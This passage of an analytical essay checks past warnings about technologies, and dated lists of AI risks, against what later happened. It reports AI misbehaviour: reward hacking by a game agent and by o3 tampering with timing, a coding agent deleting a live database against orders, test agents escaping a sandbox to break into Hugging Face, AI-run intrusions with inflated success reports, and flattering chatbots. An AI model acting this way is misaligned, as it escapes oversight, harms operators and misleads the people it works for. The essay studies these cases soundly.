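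Even if Hinton had been right about images, his advice would not have followed from that. Suppose reading scans takes 40 per cent of radiologists' time and AI halves that time. The same staff can then handle 25 per cent more patients. If faster service leads doctors to refer 30 per cent more patients, the hospital needs 4 per cent more radiologists.

### Firms, programmers and revenue

A slow rise in AI use shows that forecasters were too optimistic only if they predicted a faster rise on the same measure. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. The bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months, and a researcher could compare those answers with what the firms later did. The share measures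 how many firms use AI but not how much each one uses it, since a firm counts equally whether one employee drafts letters with AI or AI handles every order.

Output can also grow more slowly than use. MIT Sloan's September 2026 article *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match. If both figures applied to the same programmers, activity would be 2.8 times its old level and releases 1.3 times. Someone who assumed that releases would rise in proportion to coding activity would then have predicted more than twice the actual number, even with a perfect forecast of how much programmers would use AI.

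Revenue has surprised people in the other direction. In May 2026 the French technology site Clubic reported that Anthropic had planned its computing capacity for tenfold growth a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that revenue and usage had instead grown at an annualised rate of about eighty times in the first quarter. If he annualised by compounding, revenue roughly tripled in three months, whereas the plan implied growth of about 1.8 times. Revenue at the end of the quarter would then have been about 70 per cent above plan, a serious miss but much smaller than the comparison of ten with eighty suggests.

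A verdict on revenue can also go out of date within months. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner sketched AI revenue of about $100 billion a year by mid-2026. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judged revenue to be well behind that pace, citing spring figures of about $25 billion for OpenAI and $19 to $20 billion for Anthropic. A source told Reuters that Anthropic's annualised revenue alone had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

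### Do people underestimate benchmarks and overestimate adoption?

The 2025 survey is the fairest test of this summary because the same people forecast benchmark scores and revenue at the same time. Their forecasts were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one, and they predicted only about half the revenue that the companies earned. Outside the benchmarks, they clearly overestimated only public worry, which is not a measure of adoption. *AI 2027* also fits the summary poorly, since it overestimated progress on SWE-bench and slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue.

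The summary may seem true because different people made the two kinds of forecast. The best-known adoption forecasts came from company executives and famous scientists, who had products to promote or were making a passing remark. Most benchmark forecasts came from people who knew their forecasts would be scored. When the same team makes both kinds, the difference is less clear. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, graded 69 of its own forecasts and counted 33 right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. With half credit for partly right forecasts, it scored 63 per cent on research, 75 per cent on industry and 38 per cent on investment, with at most 16 forecasts on each topic. Many of the misses came true after the one-year deadline.

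The choice of questions can also produce the pattern. Contest organisers tend to pick benchmarks on which AI still scores poorly. The best score on MATH was already 6.9 per cent when people made their forecasts, and it could not fall. The forecast of 12.7 per cent could therefore be at most 5.8 points too high, but up to 87.3 points too low. Forecasts that machines will take over most taxi rides or replace an entire profession are already near the top of the range, so they can hardly be too low.

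Faults in a benchmark can make a forecast look too high or too low. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had kept SWE-bench scores below the forecast of 88 per cent, because earlier checks had found errors in only 5 to 10 per cent of the problems. But in February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, all of which models had often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of those 138 had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, so a model that solved every problem correctly might have scored only 84 per cent. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores.

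Other benchmarks changed after people had made their forecasts. OSWorld's organisers altered most of its tasks in July 2025, and Epoch AI later corrected errors in 42 per cent of FrontierMath's problems. Such changes can make a forecaster's prediction of AI capabilities look more or less accurate than it was.

Forecasters have underestimated benchmark scores more often than they have overestimated them, especially before sudden jumps such as Minerva's. Forecasts that AI would soon replace whole groups of workers have usually been too early. But raising every benchmark forecast and lowering every revenue forecast at the start of 2025 to correct for these tendencies would have made the survey's SWE-bench and revenue forecasts less accurate.

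## Checking early warnings about earlier technologies

A forecast of harm is harder to score than a forecast of a test result or a company's revenue, because people may act to prevent the harm. If someone warns that a dam will burst and engineers then strengthen it, the dam's survival does not prove the warning wrong. Past warnings can still help people judge new ones, but only after researchers have worked out what happened in each case and why.

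### Sorting warnings and harms

For each technology, a researcher lists the harms that people warned of and the harms that occurred. Comparing the lists shows which warnings came true, which did not, and which harms came without warning. Nobody can count the fourth group, harms that no one warned of and that never occurred, but the researcher can still calculate what share of warnings came true and what share of harms had a warning. The same sorting works for AI, although many of its possible harms are too recent to place.

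Researchers have to decide in advance what counts as a warning. Somebody has objected to almost every new technology, so if a vague letter to a newspaper counts, nearly every harm had a warning. A stricter rule would require a warning to name the harm, explain how the technology would cause it, and appear before most experts accepted the danger.

Warnings of harm that did not occur should be divided further into false alarms, where the harm failed to occur for reasons other than the precautions people took, and warnings that helped prevent the harm. A researcher who counts prevented harms as false alarms will treat the most useful warnings as mistakes and underestimate how reliable warnings are.

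Restrictions on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators, are a clear case of prevention. In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light, and in 1987 governments agreed to restrict them. Estimates of how much illness the restrictions prevented are uncertain because they depend on models of what would have happened otherwise. But the warning was not a false alarm, because scientists had already measured the damage to the ozone layer.

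In less clear cases, researchers can look at places that ignored the warning, what happened after people relaxed the precautions, or experiments that tested the danger directly.

### Asbestos and leaded petrol

The best-known collection of past warnings is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). Its 14 case studies cover well-known hazards whose effects scientists understood well enough to judge how governments had responded. Most of the authors had taken part in the events they described. For example, Joe Farman, who discovered the hole in the ozone layer, wrote the chapter on the gases that caused it. The editors chose topics for the second volume (2013) with advice from the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of specialists in occupational and environmental health.

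Asbestos had one of the longest delays between warning and action. Mining of white asbestos began in Canada in 1879, and in 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that the dust was injuring workers. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* describes how slowly the authorities responded. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931, after a government study found that 66 per cent of employees who had done the work for at least 20 years had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. Inspectors had brought only two prosecutions under these rules by 1968. Britain and the European Union adopted full bans in 1998 and 1999, a century after Deane's report.

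The length of the delay depends on which harm a researcher counts. Asbestos also causes mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. Deane had warned of lung damage, not of this cancer. Researchers in South Africa established a strong link between asbestos and mesothelioma around 1960, so the delay for this disease was about 40 years.

Action on asbestos was easier to put off because the diseases it causes take decades to appear, 20 to 25 years for lung cancer and about 40 for mesothelioma. Many factories were reducing dust in the meantime, so their managers could always say that sick workers had breathed the worse air of the past and that current conditions were safe. Nobody could disprove this for another two decades or more. Gee and Greenberg cite a study for Greenpeace which estimated that banning asbestos in the Netherlands in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared 34,000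 of the 52,600 victims expected between 1969 and 2030.

An expert predicted both the harm from leaded petrol and the delay in noticing it. In the early 1920s, General Motors found that a lead compound stopped its new engines from knocking. When the US Surgeon General asked about the danger to the public, the company's chief chemist replied that streets would probably be free of lead, although he had no experimental data. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* recounts that the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned in 1925 that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed. The United States and Europe phased out leaded petrol 50 to 70 years later, and lead levels in children's blood then fell quickly.

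These histories show that authorities can ignore a sound warning for decades. But the agency started with known harms and looked back for the people who had foreseen them, so its cases are no basis for estimating how often warnings are sound. The table illustrates this problem with 200 hypothetical technologies, 20 of which cause serious harm.

| | Serious harm came | No serious harm came |
|---|---|---|
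| Someone warned | 18 | 90 |
| Nobody warned | 2 | 90 |

A book about the 20 harmful technologies would show that people had warned of 18 of them, or 90 per cent. But people issued 108 warnings altogether, so only 17 per cent came true. A reader could easily confuse the two percentages and put far too much trust in the next warning.

### The search for false alarms

The European Environment Agency acknowledged in 2001 that all its cases were harms that governments had missed. It had asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precautions but found none it considered suitable. The second volume therefore includes *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's review of alleged false alarms.

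The 88 cases came from interviews and published criticism of regulation. A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had imposed some measure against the suspected risk and later evidence had given scientists high confidence, at least 67 per cent, that the risk was not real. About a third of the cases turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled. Most of the rest had led to no regulation, involved other risks that the critics had overlooked, or were trade-offs between two dangers.

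Only four of the 88 cases passed. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a plant disease to ruin much of the harvest again. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people. American regulators were also slow to allow the irradiation of food to kill germs. The fourth case was the 1976 campaign to vaccinate all Americans against swine flu.

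The swine flu campaign began after 12 soldiers at an army base fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918–19 pandemic, and no new flu strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. The government set aside $135 million for vaccine and immunised 40 million people, but the epidemic never came. Some people died as a result of the campaign.

A false alarm can still be a reasonable forecast. The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented a pandemic of that size, the $135 million for the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme was worth spending at any pandemic probability above about 3.5 per cent. This calculation leaves out inflation, the harm the vaccine did and the people it would have failed to protect, all of which change the threshold. Hansen and Tickner think that even with hindsight the decision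 to vaccinate was not obviously wrong.

The review's count of false alarms is low partly because Hansen and Tickner include only warnings that led a government to impose restrictions. They therefore leave out the 1998 study of 12 children that suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Large studies later found no such link, but many British parents had already refused the vaccine. The definition makes sense in a study of regulation, but someone who wants to know how far to trust warnings should count this case.

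The classification is also open to dispute. The review first appeared as *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox objected in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) that it labelled some risks "real" although nobody had demonstrated any harm. He argued, for example, that it treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. If he is right, the method could explain why the review found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

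The 88 cases were accusations of over-regulation, not a sample of warnings, so the figure of four out of 88 can't be used to estimate how likely a new warning is to be false. The cases are still reasonable evidence that critics often call a risk imaginary before the science has settled.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses or genes for antibiotic resistance would escape from a laboratory and cause an epidemic. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to postpone the most worrying experiments. About 150 people met the following February at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where AI scientists held their own meeting in 2009. They agreed that most work could resume under safeguards matched to the estimated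 danger, including the use of bacterial strains too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed rules in 1976.

No epidemic followed. The safeguards could explain this up to 1978, but the institutes then began to relax the rules and the number of experiments grew enormously. Government scientists tested the fear directly by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The mice almost never became infected, although the virus itself infects them easily. The warning was therefore largely a false alarm for ordinary experiments. The evidence is weaker for work with dangerous germs, because laboratories kept strict safeguards for it.

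The organisers of the Asilomar meeting left biological weapons off the agenda, so the meeting dealt thoroughly with accidents but not deliberate misuse. The Soviet Union later used the new methods in a secret weapons programme.

### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of millionths of a millimetre. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the American engineer Eric Drexler described tiny machines that could copy themselves and might consume all living things. This idea, which became known as "grey goo", received wide publicity after 2000, though nobody could build such a machine.

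Nobody has built a self-replicating nanomachine since the grey goo warning, and precautions are not the reason. The forecast has so far been a false alarm, but the warning was also about what such machines would do if they existed, and that part remains untested. Drexler himself argued in 2004 that manufacturers would not need machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment.

The products that companies did sell contained very small particles and fibres. Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering concluded in 2004 that these deserved more attention than grey goo, because people might breathe them in. In 2008 researchers injected long carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice and saw inflammation like that from asbestos. The World Health Organization's cancer agency later classified one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans. The European Environment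 Agency was still treating nanotechnology as an emerging issue in 2013. No epidemic of disease has followed, but diseases like those from asbestos would take decades to appear, so the more modest warning remains unresolved.

### The year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Programmers had known this for decades, and public warnings multiplied in the 1990s. Some people predicted failures of banks, power grids and air traffic control. Gartner estimated that repairs would cost between $300 billion and $600 billion worldwide.

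The computer failures of January 2000 were mostly small. American officials lost data from some spy satellites for several hours. An uncorrected program in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women, and the hospital did not notice for months. In 2001, the European Environment Agency mentioned the year 2000 problem as a possible false alarm.

The Year 2000 computer fault made programs fail when engineers set clocks forward in tests, and repairing the programs prevented some of those failures. But countries that had prepared much less, including Italy and Russia, also had few serious problems. This suggests that the predictions of social collapse were probably false alarms, although the comparison is imperfect because these countries relied less on computers and could use software that American companies had already corrected. The narrower warning,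 that important programs would fail unless someone fixed them, belongs with the warnings about harms that were prevented.

### Social media and earlier panics

When MySpace and similar sites became popular in the mid-2000s, the main public fear was that adults would use them to find and abuse children. In 2006 the US House of Representatives voted to make many schools and libraries block such sites, but the bill never became law. The abuse was real, but a Harvard-led task force reported in 2008 that children more often faced bullying, usually from other children.

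Researchers later turned to depression, political division and false news. The evidence on mental health remains disputed. In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski reported that the use of digital technology accounted for at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in teenagers' well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. A small average could still hide serious harm to a minority, and a correlation cannot show whether screen use causes unhappiness or results from it. Studies using stronger methods have found some harm. One compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006, and found that students' mental health worsened after it arrived. Those students used an early version of one site, so the result may not apply to children using today's video apps.

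There is a historical case for discounting such fears. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, notes that in 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston declared that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on film and radio. Similar alarms followed over comic books, television and video games. In Orben's account, each panic has four stages. The public becomes worried about a new technology, politicians ask scientists for answers, and the scientists start from scratch because they have no theory to carry over from earlier media. Before they reach useful conclusions, the public starts worrying about a newer technology and the cycle restarts.

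This history justifies some doubt when people make the old accusations against a new medium. It does not show that the earlier fears were false, because by Orben's account people dropped them when something newer came along, not because evidence had settled the matter. Orben also expects some future technologies to be harmful. She and J. Nathan Matias argued in a later Science paper, summarised by the University of Cambridge, that research on digital harms is too slow to hold companies to account. They want researchers to start testing remedies before they have full proof of harm.

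A forecaster who compares a new technology with comic books, one of Orben's examples, will expect a false alarm, while one who compares it with asbestos, one of the European Environment Agency's cases, will expect decades of neglected harm. Neither set of cases is a fair sample, so the forecaster should explain why the new technology resembles one more than the other. Relevant evidence includes whether anyone has shown how the harm would occur and whether it would take years to appear.

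### Which harms people name early

| Harm | Kind of harm | When people named it | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic from engineered bacteria | Sudden, physical | Before wide use | Largely a false alarm |
| Grey goo | Sudden, physical | Before the machines existed | Machines never built |
| Collapse in January 2000 | Sudden, on a known date | Years before | Partly prevented, partly a false alarm |
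| Poisoning from leaded petrol | Slow, from mass use | As sales began | Came |
| Asbestosis | Slow, physical | About 20 years after mining began | Came |
| Mesothelioma from asbestos | Slow, physical | About 80 years after mining began | Came |
| Addiction to radio dramas | Slow, from mass use | As radio spread | Never established |
| Social media's effect on teenagers' mood | Slow, from mass use and companies' design choices | Mostly after wide use | Disputed |

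People tend to warn of dramatic physical disasters early, perhaps because a single event is easy to imagine and describe. Their warnings more often come late when a harm builds up slowly across millions of people or arises from how a company makes money. In its first years, Facebook had no "like" button and sold little advertising, so critics could hardly have studied how either affected users.

Important exceptions include Henderson's warning of slow, diffuse lead poisoning and critics' worries about radio's gradual effects on children, which began almost as soon as families bought sets. These warnings concerned harms that people already recognised. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and people had worried about addiction to novels long before radio. Whether people foresee a harm may therefore depend as much on how familiar it is as on how dramatic it is. The cases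 are too few, and too deliberately chosen, to show which matters more.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Harms that people recognise late are also harder to undo. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but its harms are hard to foresee. By the time the harms are plain, other technologies and institutions have adapted to it, so changing it is slow, disruptive and expensive.

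Collingridge recommended technologies that are easy to correct. Suppose that restricting a product at launch would cost $10 million, while waiting would lead to $50 million in damage and $100 million in costs to change the product if it proved harmful. Early action is cheaper on average if the chance of harm exceeds 10 in 150, or about 7 per cent. If a more flexible design reduces the later cost of change to $20 million, the threshold rises to about 14 per cent, so waiting for better evidence is reasonable at a higher chance of harm.

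Asilomar fits this advice, because scientists restricted their work early and relaxed the rules as they learned more. Leaded petrol fits the dilemma only partly. In 1925 there was a credible warning, the product was new, and alcohol could have stopped engine knock equally well, but the companies stood to earn much less from alcohol. The European Environment Agency notes that the costs of prevention are usually immediate and fall on identifiable groups, while the costs of inaction come later and are spread more widely. Better foresight would not have been enough to stop leaded petrol, because the people who could have stopped it had already heard the warning.

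## Checking which AI risks were named early and which were missed

As with older technologies, a fair check of AI warnings uses lists that researchers published before the harms appeared. Three such lists cover accidents (2016), deliberate misuse (2018) and language models (2021). The earliest warnings about AI came decades before these lists and made far fewer claims.

### Turing, Wiener and Good

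In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) said that if thinking machines were possible, they would soon outstrip human abilities, and people should then expect them to take control at some stage. He did not say when or how this would happen. He also expected intellectuals to oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs, though he thought this fear was probably mistaken.

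In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that a machine can be dangerous without being more intelligent than people, because it may act too fast for them to understand and correct it. In one of his examples, a factory programmed for maximum production fills up with unsaleable bottles and bankrupts its owner before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. In another, a machine trained on war games wins on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener concluded that people must be sure that the purpose they give such a machine is the one they really want.

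In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early, and he did not mean the prediction mainly as a warning.

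Good also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. His argument about what would happen after it was built remains untested, as does Turing's argument about control. Wiener's warning has come true in many small ways, though it was easier to fulfil because it gave no date or scale.

### Three dated lists

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists five ways a badly designed AI system could cause accidents and illustrates them with an office cleaning robot. The robot might break a vase because that is quicker than going around it (a negative side effect), or switch off its cameras so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). It might throw out someone's phone because nobody has time to check each decision, put a wet mop in a socket while experimenting, or use methods in a factory that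 are safe only in an office. Amodei and colleagues supported work on security, privacy and economic harm but did not cover these subjects in the paper.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) covered only deliberate attacks using technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. It included threats to computer systems, physical security and politics, but left out accidents and indirect threats such as mass unemployment.

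*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) described 21 risks and labelled each "observed" or "anticipated". It excluded models that combine language with images, and risks that depended on capabilities several years away. Only the anticipated risks can count as foresight, because there was already evidence of the others. Researchers had found, for example, that GPT-3 linked the word "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23 per cent of test cases. Of the 11 risks listed under misuse, conversation with chatbots, and effects on the economy and environment, eight were labelled anticipated.

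None of these researchers gave probabilities for the risks, so their lists can't be given Brier scores. Brundage and colleagues said that their scenarios were not definitive forecasts. The lists can show whether someone had thought of a harm, but adding risks to a list can only improve its result on that test. The table marks a risk as "came" if the harm happened outside a laboratory, even on a small scale.

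| Risk | Who named it | What has happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines take control | Turing; Good, with conditions | Has not happened | Unresolved; Good's date was wrong |
| Systems satisfy the measure and not the aim | Wiener; Amodei and colleagues | Games by 2016, chatbots and coding by 2025, a real break-in in 2026 | Named early, came |
| Fraud by impersonation | Brundage and colleagues; Weidinger and colleagues | Cloned voice by 2019; a loss of about $25 million in a 2024 case | Named early, came |
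| AI-run cyber intrusion | Brundage and colleagues | About 30 targets in 2025; Hugging Face in 2026 | Named early, came after their five-year window |
| Mass-produced false text | Brundage and colleagues; Weidinger and colleagues | In wide use by 2024; little measured effect | Came, with smaller effects than feared so far |
| Deepfakes decide elections | Brundage and colleagues warned of fake videos of leaders | Dozens of known cases in 2024; no proven change of result | Not seen at the feared scale |
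| Help with biological weapons | Not a heading in any of the three lists | No clear benefit to novices in a 2025 trial | Unresolved |
| Mass unemployment | Brundage and colleagues excluded it; Weidinger and colleagues thought it fairly unlikely soon | Has not happened | Not seen so far |
| Fewer jobs for beginners | Weidinger and colleagues named the tasks, but not beginners | A gap in employment by 2025, wider in 2026 | Partly named; cause disputed |
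| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Weidinger and colleagues, briefly | Widely reported by 2025; scale uncertain | Named, with little weight |
| Chatbots reinforce delusions | Not a heading in any of the three lists | Reported cases, mostly since 2025 | Others named it; cause and scale uncertain |
| Sexual imagery without consent | Brundage and colleagues, as a threat to trust in video | Spreading since late 2017 | Known early, with little weight |

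### Satisfying the measure and not the aim

An example of reward hacking appeared in 2016, the same year as the list. OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, and it learned to circle a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets. It kept crashing and never finished the race, but on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players.

Reward hacking persisted in more capable systems. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in about 30 per cent of its attempts at one set of research tasks. When METR asked it to make a program faster, for example, it sometimes tampered with the timing instead. On a larger set of tasks, it cheated in only 0.7 per cent of attempts. METR suspected that the rate was higher in the first set because the model could see how its work would be scored. The rate depends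 heavily on the test, so neither figure shows how often o3 cheats in ordinary use.

The record on the other problems on the list is more mixed. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database after its user had told it to change nothing, a clear case of a harmful side effect. A 2021 study by Andrew Wong and colleagues found that a widely used hospital program for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of the cases at the University of Michigan's hospital. The program may have failed because the setting was new, although its developer had also measured success differently. Harm from experimenting during training has been less visible, probably because most commercial systems did most of their learning before they began acting in the world.

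### Break-ins run by AI

In 2018 Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. They cited a survey at Black Hat, a computer security conference, in which 62 per cent of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. Nobody can say with confidence whether that forecast was right, because outsiders often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI, ordinary automation or human labour.

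Anthropic reported the best-documented early case in November 2025, more than seven years after the list. It said that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. By Anthropic's estimate, AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people intervened at only a few decisions in each attack. Claude's output also overstated its successes and sometimes included supposedly stolen passwords that did not work. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little evidence for others to check its account.

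In July 2026, AI agents escaped an OpenAI test of their hacking skills and, without a human attacker, broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them.

This event combined two risks that researchers had listed separately. Amodei and colleagues had described systems that pursue a score in harmful ways, but they set security aside. Brundage and colleagues had described automated hacking, but only by people who intended harm. Neither list covered an accidental cyberattack, though someone who read both could have combined the two ideas. The timing also fits Wiener's warning about speed. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

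### GPT-2 and mass-produced text

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), and released only a version about a twelfth of that size. It feared that people would use the full model for misleading news, impersonation, abuse, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

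OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model probably prevented little harm. Two computer science graduates had already built and published a similar model in August 2019. In a Cornell University survey, readers gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version OpenAI had already released. No wave of false news followed the full release, so OpenAI's warning about misuse was largely a false alarm for GPT-2 itself.

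The same warning proved more accurate for later models, which made text easier to produce. By May 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had counted more than 1,200 unreliable sites filled with AI-written articles. In May 2024, OpenAI described five covert political campaigns that had used its models, but none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads, meaning they had hardly reached real audiences.

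### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

Brundage and colleagues warned in 2018 of realistic videos in which leaders appear to make inflammatory remarks. By January 2024, with elections due in countries that held about half the world's population, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked false information as the most serious global risk of the next two years.

Researchers who counted cases afterwards found far fewer than such fears implied. Britain's Alan Turing Institute identified 16 viral cases of AI-made falsehoods or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the European Union and French elections combined. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined cases that Wired magazine had collected from around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them. Venezuelan journalists, for example, used AI newsreaders to avoid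 arrest. Kapoor and Narayanan thought most of the deceptive cases would have been cheap to make without AI.

These counts leave out anything that spread only in private messages, and they do not measure votes. A deepfake would rarely decide an election. For example, if one reached 5 per cent of voters and made one in 100 of them switch sides, 0.05 per cent of all voters would switch and the margin would change by 0.1 percentage points. That would reverse only an extremely close result, though such results do occur.

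Later events and experiments partly support a 2018 warning by Brundage and colleagues that good forgeries would make it easier for people to deny genuine evidence. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-made. Experiments published that year by Kaylyn Schiff and colleagues found that politicians could win back some support by calling a true scandal fake if people had read about it, but not if they had seen a video. Trust in video had therefore held up better than Brundage and colleagues feared.

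### Biological weapons

Biological weapons became prominent in debates about AI only after the three lists were published. In July 2023 Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had worked on the 2016 and 2018 lists, told a US Senate committee there was a substantial risk that AI would enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks within two to three years.

The research group Active Site tested part of this claim in the summer of 2025. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks similar to steps in producing a virus, and randomly assigned them to use either AI models or only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group.

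Those percentages amount to about four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the data are compatible with AI making success anywhere from about a fifth as likely to almost three times as likely. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It provides little evidence about trained biologists, and AI models have improved considerably since then.

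No large attack carried out with AI's help is publicly known, but the warning could still be correct. Companies have added safeguards to their models, which may have prevented attacks. Large attacks were also so rare before AI that several years without one would be likely even if AI had doubled the risk.

### Unemployment and entry-level jobs

Predictions of mass unemployment are as old as the field. Wiener wrote in 1950 that automation would cause far worse unemployment than the depression of the 1930s had. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Their estimate was of what machines could technically do, not how many people would lose their jobs, but many readers took it as a forecast of unemployment.

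Weidinger and colleagues were more cautious in 2021. They considered widespread unemployment a relatively low risk in the short to medium term and worried more that AI would create a few well-paid jobs and many poor ones. Five years later, their judgement about unemployment has held up. They also named customer service and programming as work that language models might take over, but did not predict that young people would suffer first.

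The clearest sign of harm has appeared in the employment of young workers. Using American payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. Software development and customer service were among the affected occupations. In their August 2026 update, the gap was 19 per cent, but they found no widespread displacement of workers.

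Economists disagree about whether AI caused the gap. Other possible causes include the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022, overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic, and a tax change that made American software development more expensive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firms, which rules out causes that affected all of a firm's staff equally, but firms may still have cut programmers for reasons other than AI. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in Denmark in 2023 and 2024, though an average across all workers could hide a loss for beginners.

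### Dependence on chatbots

Emotional dependence on chatbots was partly foreseen. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1976 that brief contact with ELIZA, his simple chatbot of the 1960s, could induce delusional thinking in normal people. Weidinger and colleagues gave the example of an anxious, lonely user whose chatbot falsely claims to be a qualified therapist. They warned that people might trust such systems too much and that companies might use information from conversations to build "addictive applications". They also described a test in which a medical chatbot told a fictitious patient to commit suicide.

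However, they gave dependence only a few words and treated it mostly as a route to bad advice or lost privacy. Amodei and colleagues had written in 2016 that systems which only make recommendations, such as speech systems, usually had limited potential to cause harm. This was a poor guide to the risks of systems that hundreds of millions of people would confide in, although it was reasonable if harm meant a robot breaking things.

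The specific danger of delusions was named later, in 2023, when the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots might feed them in people prone to psychosis. Reports of such cases multiplied in 2025. That April, OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The problem was partly another case of a system scoring well on a measure without achieving the aim behind it.

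The scale of the harm is uncertain. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent, about 1.2 million, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. These figures indicate how many vulnerable people might be at risk, but they don't measure how many ChatGPT made ill. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia, so 800 million people would include over 2 million with that illness even if chatbots had no effect.

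Experiments also haven't settled whether heavy chatbot use makes people lonelier. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks and found that heavier users were lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation but not the amount of use, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it.

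### Sexual imagery without consent

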